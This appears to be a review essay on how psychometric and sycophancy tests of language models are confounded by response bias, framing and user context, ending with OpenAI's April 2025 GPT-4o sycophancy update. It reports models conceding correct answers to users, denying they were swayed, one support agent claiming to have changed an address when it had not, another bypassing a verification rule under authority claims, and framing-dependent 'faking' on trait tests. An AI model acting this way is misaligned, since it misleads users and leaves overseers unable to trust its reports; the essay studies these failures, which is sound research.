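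Flan-PaLM 62B, which was trained to follow instructions, had reliability coefficients in the mid to high 0.90s. For PaLM 62B, without that training, one of these coefficients ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. In the larger instruction-trained models, simulated respondents who scored high on agreeableness scored low on aggression, as agreeable people do. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (2025), limits the claim to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations".

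In *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, a news item from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García argues that rules for AI are pointless if nobody knows what they are measuring. This is a good reason to validate tests, but all 1,250 respondents in the study were roles played by one model. The study shows that some models can play different people consistently, which doesn't mean that two models differ in personality when nobody assigns them a role.

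### Trait, bias and noise

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (June 2026), Meyer, Garcia and Wulff compared models in their default state. Their method depends on how each item is keyed. "I worry about things" is forward-keyed for neuroticism, because agreeing with it raises the score. "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, because agreeing lowers it. An anxious person agrees with the first statement and disagrees with the second, while a respondent who favours the high end of the scale agrees with both.

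They treat a response x as the sum of a trait, a bias and noise:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, b is the bias towards high or low numbers, and ε is noise. The key k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. With enough items the noise averages out, so the mean answer is θ + b on forward items (F) and 2m − θ + b on reverse items (R). Solving for the two unknowns gives

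θ = m + ½(F − R)

b = ½(F + R) − m

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on forward neuroticism items and 3.8 on reverse items, on a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3. Its trait estimate is 3 + ½(4.2 − 3.8) = 3.2, and its bias is ½(4.2 + 3.8) − 3 = 1.0. With only forward items, its neuroticism score would have been 4.2, and 1.0 of the 1.2 points above the midpoint would have come from a preference for high numbers.

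The method also works for behavioural tasks. If a lottery task always labels the risky option B, a preference for the letter B looks like a taste for risk. Making A the risky option in half the problems separates the two.

### What 56 models and 20,993 people answered

Meyer and colleagues tested 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary ones: three Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.4, two Qwen models, one Gemini model and Grok 4.2. Each model counted as one respondent and answered each item in a fresh conversation at temperature zero. The study used 29 instruments, made up of the five scales of the 300-item personality inventory that Serapio-García and colleagues used and 24 questionnaires and tasks about risk. The human comparison data came from 20,993 people who had completed the personality inventory and 1,507 who had completed the risk instruments.

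The key statistic is the correlation ρ between respondents' forward and reverse means. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means, and ρ is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both means rise together, and ρ is positive. The share of the differences due to bias is

share = σ_b² / (σ_θ² + σ_b²) = (1 + ρ) / 2

where σ_θ² and σ_b² are the variances of trait and bias across respondents.

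| | Forward-reverse correlation, five traits | Share due to bias |
|---|---|---|
| Models | +0.61 to +0.81 | 81–90% |
| People | −0.69 to −0.82 | 9–16% |

Five models gave the same number to every item, but the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74 without them. Trouble with negation doesn't explain the result either, since leaving out reverse items that contain a negation changed the correlations by at most 0.08.

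The percentages describe differences between models, so they don't mean that 81–90% of any one answer is bias. If developers train every model to be agreeable, models will differ little in agreeableness, and even a modest bias will account for most of the remaining variation in their scores. For example, if the standard deviation were 0.2 for the trait and 0.4 for the bias, bias would account for 80% of the variance. The percentage is lower for people because they differ far more in personality.

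The absolute size of the bias is therefore worth checking too. Among the open models, it fell only slightly as model size increased, and not significantly for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased. Their typical bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Because there were only ten such models, Meyer and colleagues treat these results as descriptive, and the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

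Some models tended to choose high numbers and others low ones, a pattern that a general habit of agreeing would not produce. Each model's bias was fairly stable, especially within one type of instrument. The bias is therefore a disposition of the model under those conditions, though not the one the questionnaire is meant to measure.

### Consistent answers and manufactured profiles

Psychologists often judge a scale by its internal consistency, or how closely the answers to its items rise and fall together. The usual measure is Cronbach's α, which has the same formula as the reliability of the experts' average ratings of sycophantic behaviours, with k now the number of items and r the average correlation between them. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.61 give an α of 0.94, which most researchers would call excellent. But if one model answered 5 to every item, another answered 3 and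 a third answered 1, a forward-keyed scale would show perfect consistency even though none of the answers depended on the content of the items.

Reverse items expose this. Before adding up a scale, testers flip the reverse items so that a high number always means more of the trait. A forward item then measures θ + b and a flipped reverse item θ − b. Any two items with the same key have a covariance of σ_θ² + σ_b², while two with opposite keys have σ_θ² − σ_b². A scale with five items of each kind has 20 pairs with the same key and 25 with opposite keys, so the average covariance is

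σ_θ² − σ_b² / 9

If models differ only in bias, the average is negative, and so is α.

The models' results followed this pattern closely. On instruments with few or no reverse items, the average correlation between items was 0.61, and α was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments the correlation was near zero, and α fell as low as −0.52 on one behavioural task. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse items correlated at −0.95 with internal consistency in models and at −0.41 in people.

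A tester can also manufacture a profile by choosing items. If a share p of a scale's items are reverse-keyed, its average score is

score = θ + b(1 − 2p)

The model in the earlier example, with a trait of 3.2 and a bias of 1.0, scores 4.2 with no reversed items, 3.7 if a quarter of the items are reversed, 3.2 if half are and 2.2 if all are. Only the balanced scale recovers the trait. The model would be described as anxious on the first scale and calm on the last, even though it answers in the same way.

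Meyer and colleagues want researchers to re-examine earlier profiles, including those of Serapio-García and colleagues, but this kind of bias can't explain all of the earlier evidence. Between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait in the 300-item inventory are reverse-keyed, so a general lean towards high numbers could not have produced coefficients in the high 0.90s. Flan-PaLM's simulated respondents must have responded differently to what the items said. A strong bias would, though, produce negative coefficients like those of the untrained PaLM. The two studies are compatible if a model can play many personalities but has little personality of its own that the inventory can detect.

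### Differences that bias does not explain

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, found differences between models that a general lean can't explain. They avoided questions about the self and had ten open models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how concrete, moral or emotionally arousing each word is. Repeating every rating five times gave 74.9 million ratings, which they divided into parts:

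rating = overall mean + word + model + (model × word) + noise

The "model" part is a model's overall tendency to give high or low numbers. The "model × word" part is what is left of a model's rating of a word after removing that tendency and the pattern that all the models share. This part made up 16.9% of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for association with gender. A model's deviations on one scale were also easier to predict from its own deviations on other scales than from other models' deviations.

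Some of the 16.9% could still come from a response habit. A model that uses the ends of the scale more than others would rate pleasant words too high and unpleasant ones too low, and the equation would treat each such rating as a judgment of that particular word. Kriegmair and Wulff also leave open whether the differences predict anything a model does outside the rating task.

### Leaning towards "yes" or "no"

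The best-known response bias in people is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested for it in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small-24B, Gemma-2-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, using questions about legal texts. One neutral question, for example, was whether a clause was valid or void. The other versions were "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

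In English, the plain yes/no version raised the number of answers equivalent to "void" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Braun concludes that the models are biased towards the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement. German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

The direction is less certain than this suggests. Braun compares the number of "no" answers to the "disagree" question with how often the model chose "void" in the neutral version. But answering "no" to whether you disagree that a clause is valid means you think it is valid, so the matching neutral answer is "valid". Against that baseline, "no" became less common in all five models.

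Pairing the two questions avoids the need for a neutral baseline. A consistent respondent says "yes" to exactly one of them, so its average is 50%. Braun's counts for English give these rates:

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree…?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree…?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.1% | 59.0% | 63.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 41.7% | 78.4% | 60.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 75.3% | 52.7% | 64.0% |
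| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.0% | 92.1% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 56.5% | 49.1% |

By this measure, four of the five models lean towards "yes", and GPT-4o hardly leans at all. The models may also have misread "disagree", which would distort the averages. So the data don't establish a general preference for "no".

A newer and larger test found both directions. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models questions such as whether someone who is "probably" coming to a party "might" come. For some questions the right answer was "yes" and for others "no", and the researchers scored the two groups separately:

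bias = accuracy when "yes" is right − accuracy when "no" is right

floor = the lower of the two accuracies

A model that always says "yes" has a bias of +1 and a floor of 0. Qwen3-0.6B was close to this, with a bias of +0.84 and a floor of 0.095, although its overall accuracy of 54.8% would suggest a mediocre reasoner. Granite 3.2 8B leaned towards "no", with a bias of −0.60. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a bias of +0.10 and Claude Opus 4.7 had a bias of −0.25. Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5, the level of a coin toss. Hasan and colleagues switched off or minimised reasoning wherever a model allowed it, so these results describe quick answers.

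Opus 4.7's response bias came from negated questions such as "Is it false that…?" On questions without a negation, it got 89% right when the correct answer was "yes" and 87% when it was "no". A bias measured with one kind of question may therefore not appear with another.

### Desirable answers and faking

Balanced keying doesn't remove social desirability bias. Someone who wants to look good will agree with "I am kind" and disagree with "I insult people". In Meyer and colleagues' equation, this bias counts as part of the trait, because the answers depend on the content of the items.

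*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) found social desirability bias in GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and other models of that time by changing how many of 100 personality items appeared in one prompt. When the number increased from 1 to 20, GPT-4's extraversion score rose from 3.00 to 3.74 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift over five traits was 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 88th percentile.

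After seeing five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify that they came from a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey affected its scores about as much as showing it five items at once. Reversing all the items roughly halved the shift in scores, so a habit of agreeing can't be the whole cause. In Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, suggests that the models picked up the pattern from training text and human feedback, without anyone intending it.

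Researchers who study prejudice try to hide which feature they are testing by giving respondents short descriptions of imaginary people that vary many features at once. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, gave four such surveys to people and to 11 open Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. People rated Muslims, and people from mainly Muslim countries, as more socially distant. Some models did the reverse and rated Syrians more favourably than Poles or Ukrainians. The effect was strongest after post-training, and negative biases still appeared in tasks where the groups were less explicit. Weeber and colleagues suspect that naming a group in the description is enough to trigger the answers that post-training rewards. If so, varying many features at once does not hide the test from models.

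Psychologists also study deliberate distortion by asking people to "fake good" or "fake bad". *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. It uses about 1,000 scenarios for each of three traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for gain), narcissism and psychopathy. Every scenario has two answers that express the trait and two that don't, in random order, so a preference for a letter or position can't explain the results.

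Describing the test as part of selection for a job at a psychological treatment centre lowered most models' scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism, and all seven models' scores for psychopathy. A prompt about a leadership post that involved hard decisions raised most models' scores for the first two traits. Neither prompt included instructions on how to answer. Asking instead for a "ruthless strategic profile" raised those two scores by more than 70 percentage points in most models.

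"Faking" may be the wrong word for this. The explicit version mainly shows that models follow instructions, and the milder ones may have led the models to answer as a suitable candidate would. The baseline was also suggestive, since it included a promise that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them. A score from this test describes how a model answers under one framing, and there may be no score free of framing to compare it with.

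### The same questionnaire in Chinese and English

Shao and colleagues studied nine models and found that questionnaire scores also change with language. Chinese versions gave higher scores for authority, loyalty, purity and social dominance, and lower ones for fairness, agreeableness and emotional stability. A general tendency to choose high numbers in Chinese can't explain this. Fairness comes from the same questionnaire as authority, loyalty and purity, and all its items are forward-keyed, so such a tendency would have raised fairness too.

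Much of each model's pattern of answers stayed the same across the two languages. A classifier trained on answers in one language could identify the model from its answers in the other up to 78% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. This is evidence that the patterns are stable, but a classifier can recognise a stable response bias as easily as a stable trait.

Missing answers make the comparison harder. After up to five attempts, 17.16% of English items and 9.48% of Chinese ones had no usable answer. Gaps were most common on items about extraversion and rare on items about dominance or harm. Shao and colleagues averaged whatever items remained, which can leave a balanced scale unbalanced. If a scale has five forward and five reverse items, and a model skips three of the reverse ones in English, the share of reverse items falls from 1/2 to 2/7. This adds 0.43b to the English score under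 the formula for item selection. With a bias of 1.0, the model would seem to have a different personality in English only because it skipped three items.

### When agreeing is always the scored answer

The same problem affects tests of suggestibility and sycophancy. If a user always asserts something false and asks "Is that right?", every "yes" counts as sycophancy, and the test can't separate deference to the user from a habit of saying yes. The remedy is to ask the same questions with a user who believes the claim and with one who doubts it, using equal numbers of true and false claims. The user's influence is then

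influence = "yes" rate when the user believes the claim − "yes" rate when the user doubts it

Three invented models show the difference:

| Model | User believes | User doubts | User's influence | Average "yes" rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the user | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 50% |
| Says yes by habit | 70% | 70% | 0 | 70% |
| Does some of both | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 60% |

A test in which the user always believes the claim would give all three the same 70%.

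Other question forms also help reduce the effect of response bias. Some of the Gudjonsson scale's questions offer two false alternatives, and a habit of saying yes doesn't determine which one a model picks. In multiple-choice tests, the user's preferred answer should appear equally often under each letter.

Adding "not" is a poor way to reverse an item. When Hasan and colleagues reworded "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that…?" to use "not correct" and "not valid", Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%. Part of the drop may come from English usage, since people often ask "Is it not correct that…?" when they expect agreement. Reversing the content is safer, for example by pairing "I worry about things" with "I keep my cool".

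Testing both users who are right and users who are wrong solves only part of the problem. In the experiment by Basta and colleagues, conceding meant accepting the user's answer in both cases, so a low criterion c could mean either that the model was deferring to the user or that it would have accepted any answer it was shown.

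## Whether test scores predict behaviour

A score corrected for response bias may still not predict behaviour outside the test. Some researchers have checked this by comparing models' self-reports with their behaviour. Others have compared one behavioural test with another, or added the kind of context a chatbot has in everyday use.

### Questionnaires against behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues gave 12 post-trained models questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits and self-regulation. The models ranged from Qwen2.5 1.5B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the sycophancy task, a model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion. Its score was how often it changed its answer. Other tasks measured risk-taking in a card game, stereotyped word associations, calibration, and whether the model's confidence stayed the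 same when it reviewed an answer.

Post-training had made answers to the questionnaires steadier, but they predicted behaviour poorly. Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction found in research on people, compared with 50% expected by chance. For Qwen3-235B, 82% of associations were in that direction.

Han and colleagues also told the models to play an agreeable character, then tested how well each score predicted whether a model was playing it. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model was playing the character by about 52 (e^3.95), while the same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03 (e^0.03). They tried three ways of writing the character, and the largest coefficient for sycophancy was 0.32, which multiplies the odds by 1.38.

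One possible reason for such results is that the Big Five describe people, and models may differ in other ways. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 items about what models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models, from 17 developers, answered every item 30 times. Factor analysis, which groups items whose answers rise and fall together, produced five scales with 100 items in total. Answers within each scale were very consistent, with a Cronbach's α of at least 0.930.

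To measure behaviour, Contreras sent 20 everyday requests to each of the 25 models and collected five replies per request, 2,500 in all. Three model judges rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows correlations across the models.

| Scale | What a high score means | Self-report and human ratings | Model judges and human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts and engages | 0.18 | 0.59 |
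| Deference | Keeps to the request, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Is original and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 |

"Deference" here is the name of a scale, not the kind of concession discussed earlier. The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Claude Opus 4.6's self-report put it far below the average model on guardedness, but human ratings put it slightly above it.

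Noisy ratings can hide a real relationship, so Contreras estimated what the correlations would be without the noise:

corrected r = r / √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the ratings)

The questionnaire's reliability was close to 1 and that of the guardedness ratings was 0.62, so correcting for measurement noise changes the correlation only from −0.14 to about −0.18. Noise therefore doesn't explain the missing relationship. For verbosity, the corrected correlation is 0.71, but with only 25 models, the interval for the uncorrected correlation ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (a correlation of 0.12).

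Part of the problem is that self-report is inconsistent across question formats. Of the 300 items, 240 were statements to rate and 60 were scenarios with four possible responses. Scenarios and statements about the same tendency ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.067, so the two formats can't both predict behaviour well.

On responsiveness, self-report correlated 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A developer who checked the questionnaire against model judges alone might have concluded that it worked. The difference between the two correlations was significant (p = 0.04), but only in a single test without correction for multiple comparisons.

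*Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs*, a Google Research paper by Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026), turns questionnaire items into situations. For example, "I am quick to express an opinion" becomes a realistic request for advice, where one course of action expresses the trait and another opposes it. The model being tested replies freely, and a model judge decides which action the reply supports. Ten people also choose between the actions in each scenario.

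The 25 models often described themselves as low in impulsiveness but tended to give impulsive advice, such as to seize an opportunity before checking the practical details. The full paper, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), adds that self-reports frequently failed to predict how the models ranked on a trait. It also explains why some mismatches are not evidence against a self-report. If nearly everyone agrees that a situation calls for quick action, even a cautious adviser should recommend it. Scenarios on which people disagree therefore reveal more about a model's own tendency.

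### Asking about the behaviour itself

Broad traits predict specific acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. What people say they intend to do in a particular situation is a better predictor, with a correlation of about 0.47. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tried this with 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-235B. They asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in the game it was about to play, rather than whether it was cautious in general.

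Each model answered the questionnaires under 54 combinations of temperature, random seed, system prompt and questionnaire version. The sycophancy questionnaire had two versions, one about judging independently and one about deferring when uncertain. The behavioural task came either later in the same conversation or in a new one. The table gives the average within-model correlation between questionnaire answers and behaviour.

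| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty (how confidence matches and follows accuracy) | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Big Five scores predicted almost nothing in either setting. The negative figures for implicit bias mean that stronger stated intentions to be unbiased went with more stereotyped word associations.

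For sycophancy, the correlation disappeared in a new conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had influenced the behaviour. If a model has just written that it intends to judge independently, those words are still in its prompt when the user disagrees. An auditor who asks about sycophancy and tests for it in the same conversation may therefore underestimate how sycophantic the model will be with users who never ask about its intentions.

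The honesty result is more encouraging for calibration because most of the correlation remained. But across all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations.

The scoring may also have created some of the correlations. The researchers reversed the sign of the behaviour score for one questionnaire version, so that a high score always meant acting in line with the policy. A model that switched to the user's view 20% of the time in every condition would therefore score +20 for the policy of deferring and −20 for the policy of independence. If it always rated independence more highly, the correlation would be −1, even though its behaviour never changed. Qwen3-235B's sycophancy in the two settings correlated at −0.96, which is puzzling because removing the questionnaire from the conversation should leave a correlation near zero.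 Kocielnik and colleagues ran further checks, but they could not do one of them cleanly because the two honesty policies are not simple opposites. They call the honesty result provisional.

Models seem to report more accurately on something they have just done. After each conversation in their question-answering study, Basta and colleagues asked the model whether the user's message had changed its answer. Five of the seven models denied it in only 1.4% to 9.0% of the cases where they had conceded to a wrong user, compared with 16.4% for Ministral 14B and 30.5% for Ministral 8B. This question is much easier than a personality item because the whole exchange is still in the prompt. The denial rates are less certain than the concession rates because human coders often disagreed about how to classify the explanations (κ = 0.47).

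### Agreeable characters and sycophantic answers

Some self-reports correlate strongly with sycophancy. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested 13 open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, using 275 characters that ranged from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each model rated how well 40 statements about agreeableness described a character, then played that character while users voiced opinions and asked for agreement. Software searched each reply for signs of agreement and scored it 1 for agreeing, 0.5 for partly agreeing and 0 for disagreeing.

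In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with users significantly more. The correlation was 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.85 in OLMo 3 7B, but −0.48 in gpt-oss-20B. Qwen3 0.6B agreed with everything, whatever character it played. (The paper's abstract gives a largest effect of 2.33 standard deviations, but the largest in its results table is 1.28.)

Llama 3.1 8B was more sycophantic when it played more agreeable characters, with a correlation of 0.87, but agreeable characters did not make it very sycophantic. Its average sycophancy score was 0.36 without a character and 0.05 with one. The standard deviation across characters was 0.08, so a character one standard deviation more agreeable than average scored about 0.87 × 0.08, or 0.07, higher. Even a character two standard deviations more agreeable than average would score only about 0.19, well below the 0.36 the model scored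 without a character. Playing a character lowered the average score in most of the models.

This helps reconcile the result with that of Han and colleagues, who compared an agreeable character with a model's default behaviour. If playing any character makes a model less sycophantic, an agreeable character may be no more sycophantic than the default, even though it is more sycophantic than a disagreeable one.

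The range of respondents matters as well. A correlation shrinks when respondents differ less. If r is the correlation in a varied group, and a narrower group has u times the standard deviation, the correlation in the narrower group is

r_narrow = u · r / √(1 − r² + u² · r²)

With r = 0.87 and u = 0.2, the formula gives a correlation of 0.33. Shah and colleagues deliberately included characters from both extremes of agreeableness. In much of their analysis, Han and colleagues compared answers from one model under different temperatures, seeds and ordinary system prompts, which leaves far less variation to predict. The figure of 0.33 is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes a linear relationship with the same amount of scatter throughout.

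The strong correlations among characters also have a simpler explanation. The prompt contained the same description of a quarrelsome critic both when the model rated the critic and when it spoke as the critic. The questionnaire may therefore measure how well a model follows a character description, which Serapio-García and colleagues had already shown some models can do. That is useful to a company designing characters for a role-playing app, but not to one choosing between models in their default state. The comparison by Contreras is closer to what that company needs.

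Kocielnik and colleagues report that differences between models' self-reports were associated with differences in their behaviour, and suggest using self-reports to help choose a model. This doesn't necessarily contradict Contreras, because Kocielnik's questions named the behaviour being tested. But with only 11 models, the evidence is limited, and a developer who already knows which behaviour matters can usually test it directly.

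### From giving up answers to breaking rules

Even if self-reports predict behaviour weakly, one behavioural test might predict another. Basta and colleagues checked whether models that gave up correct answers under pressure would also break a rule under pressure. The same seven models played customer-support agents for an invented company. The system prompt let them change a customer's email address only if the support console reported a valid verification code, and told them to trust the console's result. Users then asked for the change while claiming authority, saying that others agreed, citing a source or repeating the request.

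The table compares how often each model gave up a correct answer when the user claimed authority with how often it changed the address without valid verification. The second rate covers all kinds of pressure and the controls.

| Model | Gave up a correct answer | Changed the address without valid verification |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3% | 0 of 960 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.0% | 0 of 960 |
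| Ministral 3 14B | 74.7% | 0 of 960 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 66.0% | 12 of 960 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 62.0% | 77 of 960 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.7% | 0 of 960 |
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 5.3% | 0 of 960 |

Five models never broke the rule, and they still carried out at least 98% of the verified requests. Llama gave up nearly every correct answer but never changed an address without verification. Repetition made many models change their answers, but it did not lead any model to break the rule.

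Ministral 3B was most vulnerable to claims of authority. Among the scenarios it handled correctly without pressure, it broke the rule in 36% of the conversations in which an unverified user claimed authority, and in at most 5% under any other kind of pressure. Ministral 8B's low count is less reassuring because the model seldom used the tool correctly, so it also had few chances to misuse it. It refused 50.4% of verified requests, and in another 20.0% it told the user that it had changed the address when it had not.

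Basta and colleagues conclude that sycophancy in answers and sycophancy in actions are distinct. The data could also be explained by the support task being much easier. A model answering a law question had to work out whether the user was right, and no user offered evidence it could check. The support agent had an explicit rule and a line from the console that settled the matter. The user's claim was therefore as easy to check as those in Yang and colleagues' shallow puzzles, on which models rarely conceded.

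On this reading, a concession score might still predict behaviour in a support task with no clear rule, such as deciding whether to refund a customer who says a parcel arrived broken. Testing this would require varying the type of task and the available evidence separately. Some question-answering conversations would include a reliable note about the correct answer, and some support conversations would include only the customer's word.

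The results are also weak evidence on whether the two tendencies are correlated. Five of the seven models scored zero on the support task, which left almost no variation for a concession score to predict. A harder support task might have separated them. The zeros are also less precise than they look, because the 960 conversations came from only 30 scenarios built on one template. If the conversations were independent, a count of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. If conversations within a scenario always had the same outcome, the count would effectively be zero in 30, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 10%.

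### Conversation history and user profiles

Most sycophancy tests start with an empty conversation, but many chatbots keep a long history or a summary of information about the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* measured how real histories affect sycophancy. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then added each student's history, or a profile based on it, to ten requests for advice about personal conflicts.

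The conflicts came from Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The table gives the rate of sycophantic replies without any context, and the change in percentage points when the researchers added each type of context.

| Model | No context | With conversation history | With user profile |
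|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least sycophantic of the five models without context, but adding its 45-point change puts it at about 75%, far above GPT-5.1. A company that used the first column to choose a model for an assistant with memory could therefore pick one of the worst. The changes come from a regression that also included the students' gender and politics, so adding them to the first column gives only approximate rates.

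Information about the user may not explain the whole rise. Unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the student also raised the rate, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the prompt included a profile, it also told the model to personalise its reply, and the researchers suspect this instruction mattered more than the information in the profile. The figures for Llama 4 Scout leave out 38% of the students' histories because the model produced nonsense after reading them.

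The study also tested whether political explanations came to reflect the students' own views, using only Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini. The students rated this on a four-point scale. History alone made no significant difference, but ratings were about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher when the model could infer a student's politics from it. A test with invented users might miss this if their histories contain no hint of their views.

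*From Preference Data to Personalization* found a smaller effect with more models and tighter controls. It tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 3,298 messages written for synthetic users. A reply counted as a failure only if it agreed with a claim that needed correcting or qualifying. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the average failure rate by 6.97 points.

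Every model's rate rose, but the increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference. A long conversation about science, mathematics and coding lowered the rate by 1.45 points, while conversations with personal content raised it by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when they came from someone else. The profile's effect fell to 3.87 points when the long technical conversation came between the profile and the message.

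The two studies differ too much to say which figure is closer to real use. The students' histories were real, but each model advised them on ten conflicts from Reddit rather than on their own problems. The synthetic study used messages designed to draw out agreement, and its results measure how sensitive models are to a profile rather than how often deployed chatbots are sycophantic. Both studies show that a model's rank in an empty conversation may change once the model is given information about the user.

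### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure to foresee sycophancy came from a developer with access to both tests and user trials. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

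The news report *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong* quotes OpenAI's explanation for releasing a sycophantic update to ChatGPT. The update had done well in offline evaluations, which score a model before release, and in A/B tests, in which some users receive the new version and others keep the old one. Some expert testers had said that the model seemed "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway. The company later wrote that its evaluations "weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophantic behavior" and that the A/B tests lacked the right signals.

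The tests did not measure sycophancy well enough to produce a warning, so this was not a case of a good sycophancy score turning out to be wrong. Good results on other qualities could not make up for that gap. An A/B test that relies on users' immediate reactions can hide the problem, because a flattered user may be satisfied. OpenAI thought that user feedback, which can favour agreeable responses, had probably made the problem worse.

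Evidence on people's preferences suggests that this effect is real but modest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* examined three public collections of people's choices between two replies. In Chatbot Arena, where users compare models, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 28.4% of pairs and less agreeable in 19.8%. The gaps in the other two collections were 10.6 and 1.5 points. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. But in Chatbot Arena it was also strong for invalid moral claims, at 23.4 points, so training on such choices could reward some agreement with users who are wrong.

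The expert testers gave the most accurate warning. One episode doesn't show how often such warnings are right, since testers may also have had doubts about versions that caused no trouble. Still, testers can report problems that nobody had planned to measure, which a fixed set of scores could miss.

OpenAI changed its procedure in response. According to *OpenAI's Latest Tech Report*, an unofficial summary, problems with a model's behaviour can now block a release even if the scores are good, reviewers give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing, and some users can try a model in an optional early phase. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) describes the general principle as testing personality quirks like any other safety risk. OpenAI also promised better offline evaluations and A/B tests.

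The episode also shows why a score should come with a model version and a date. In a blog post about OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch. A sycophancy score from before the April update would have measured a model that had the same name but behaved differently.

Outsiders can check whether a developer's tests predicted what users experienced only if the developer publishes the scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration scores in the public reports on nine recent models.
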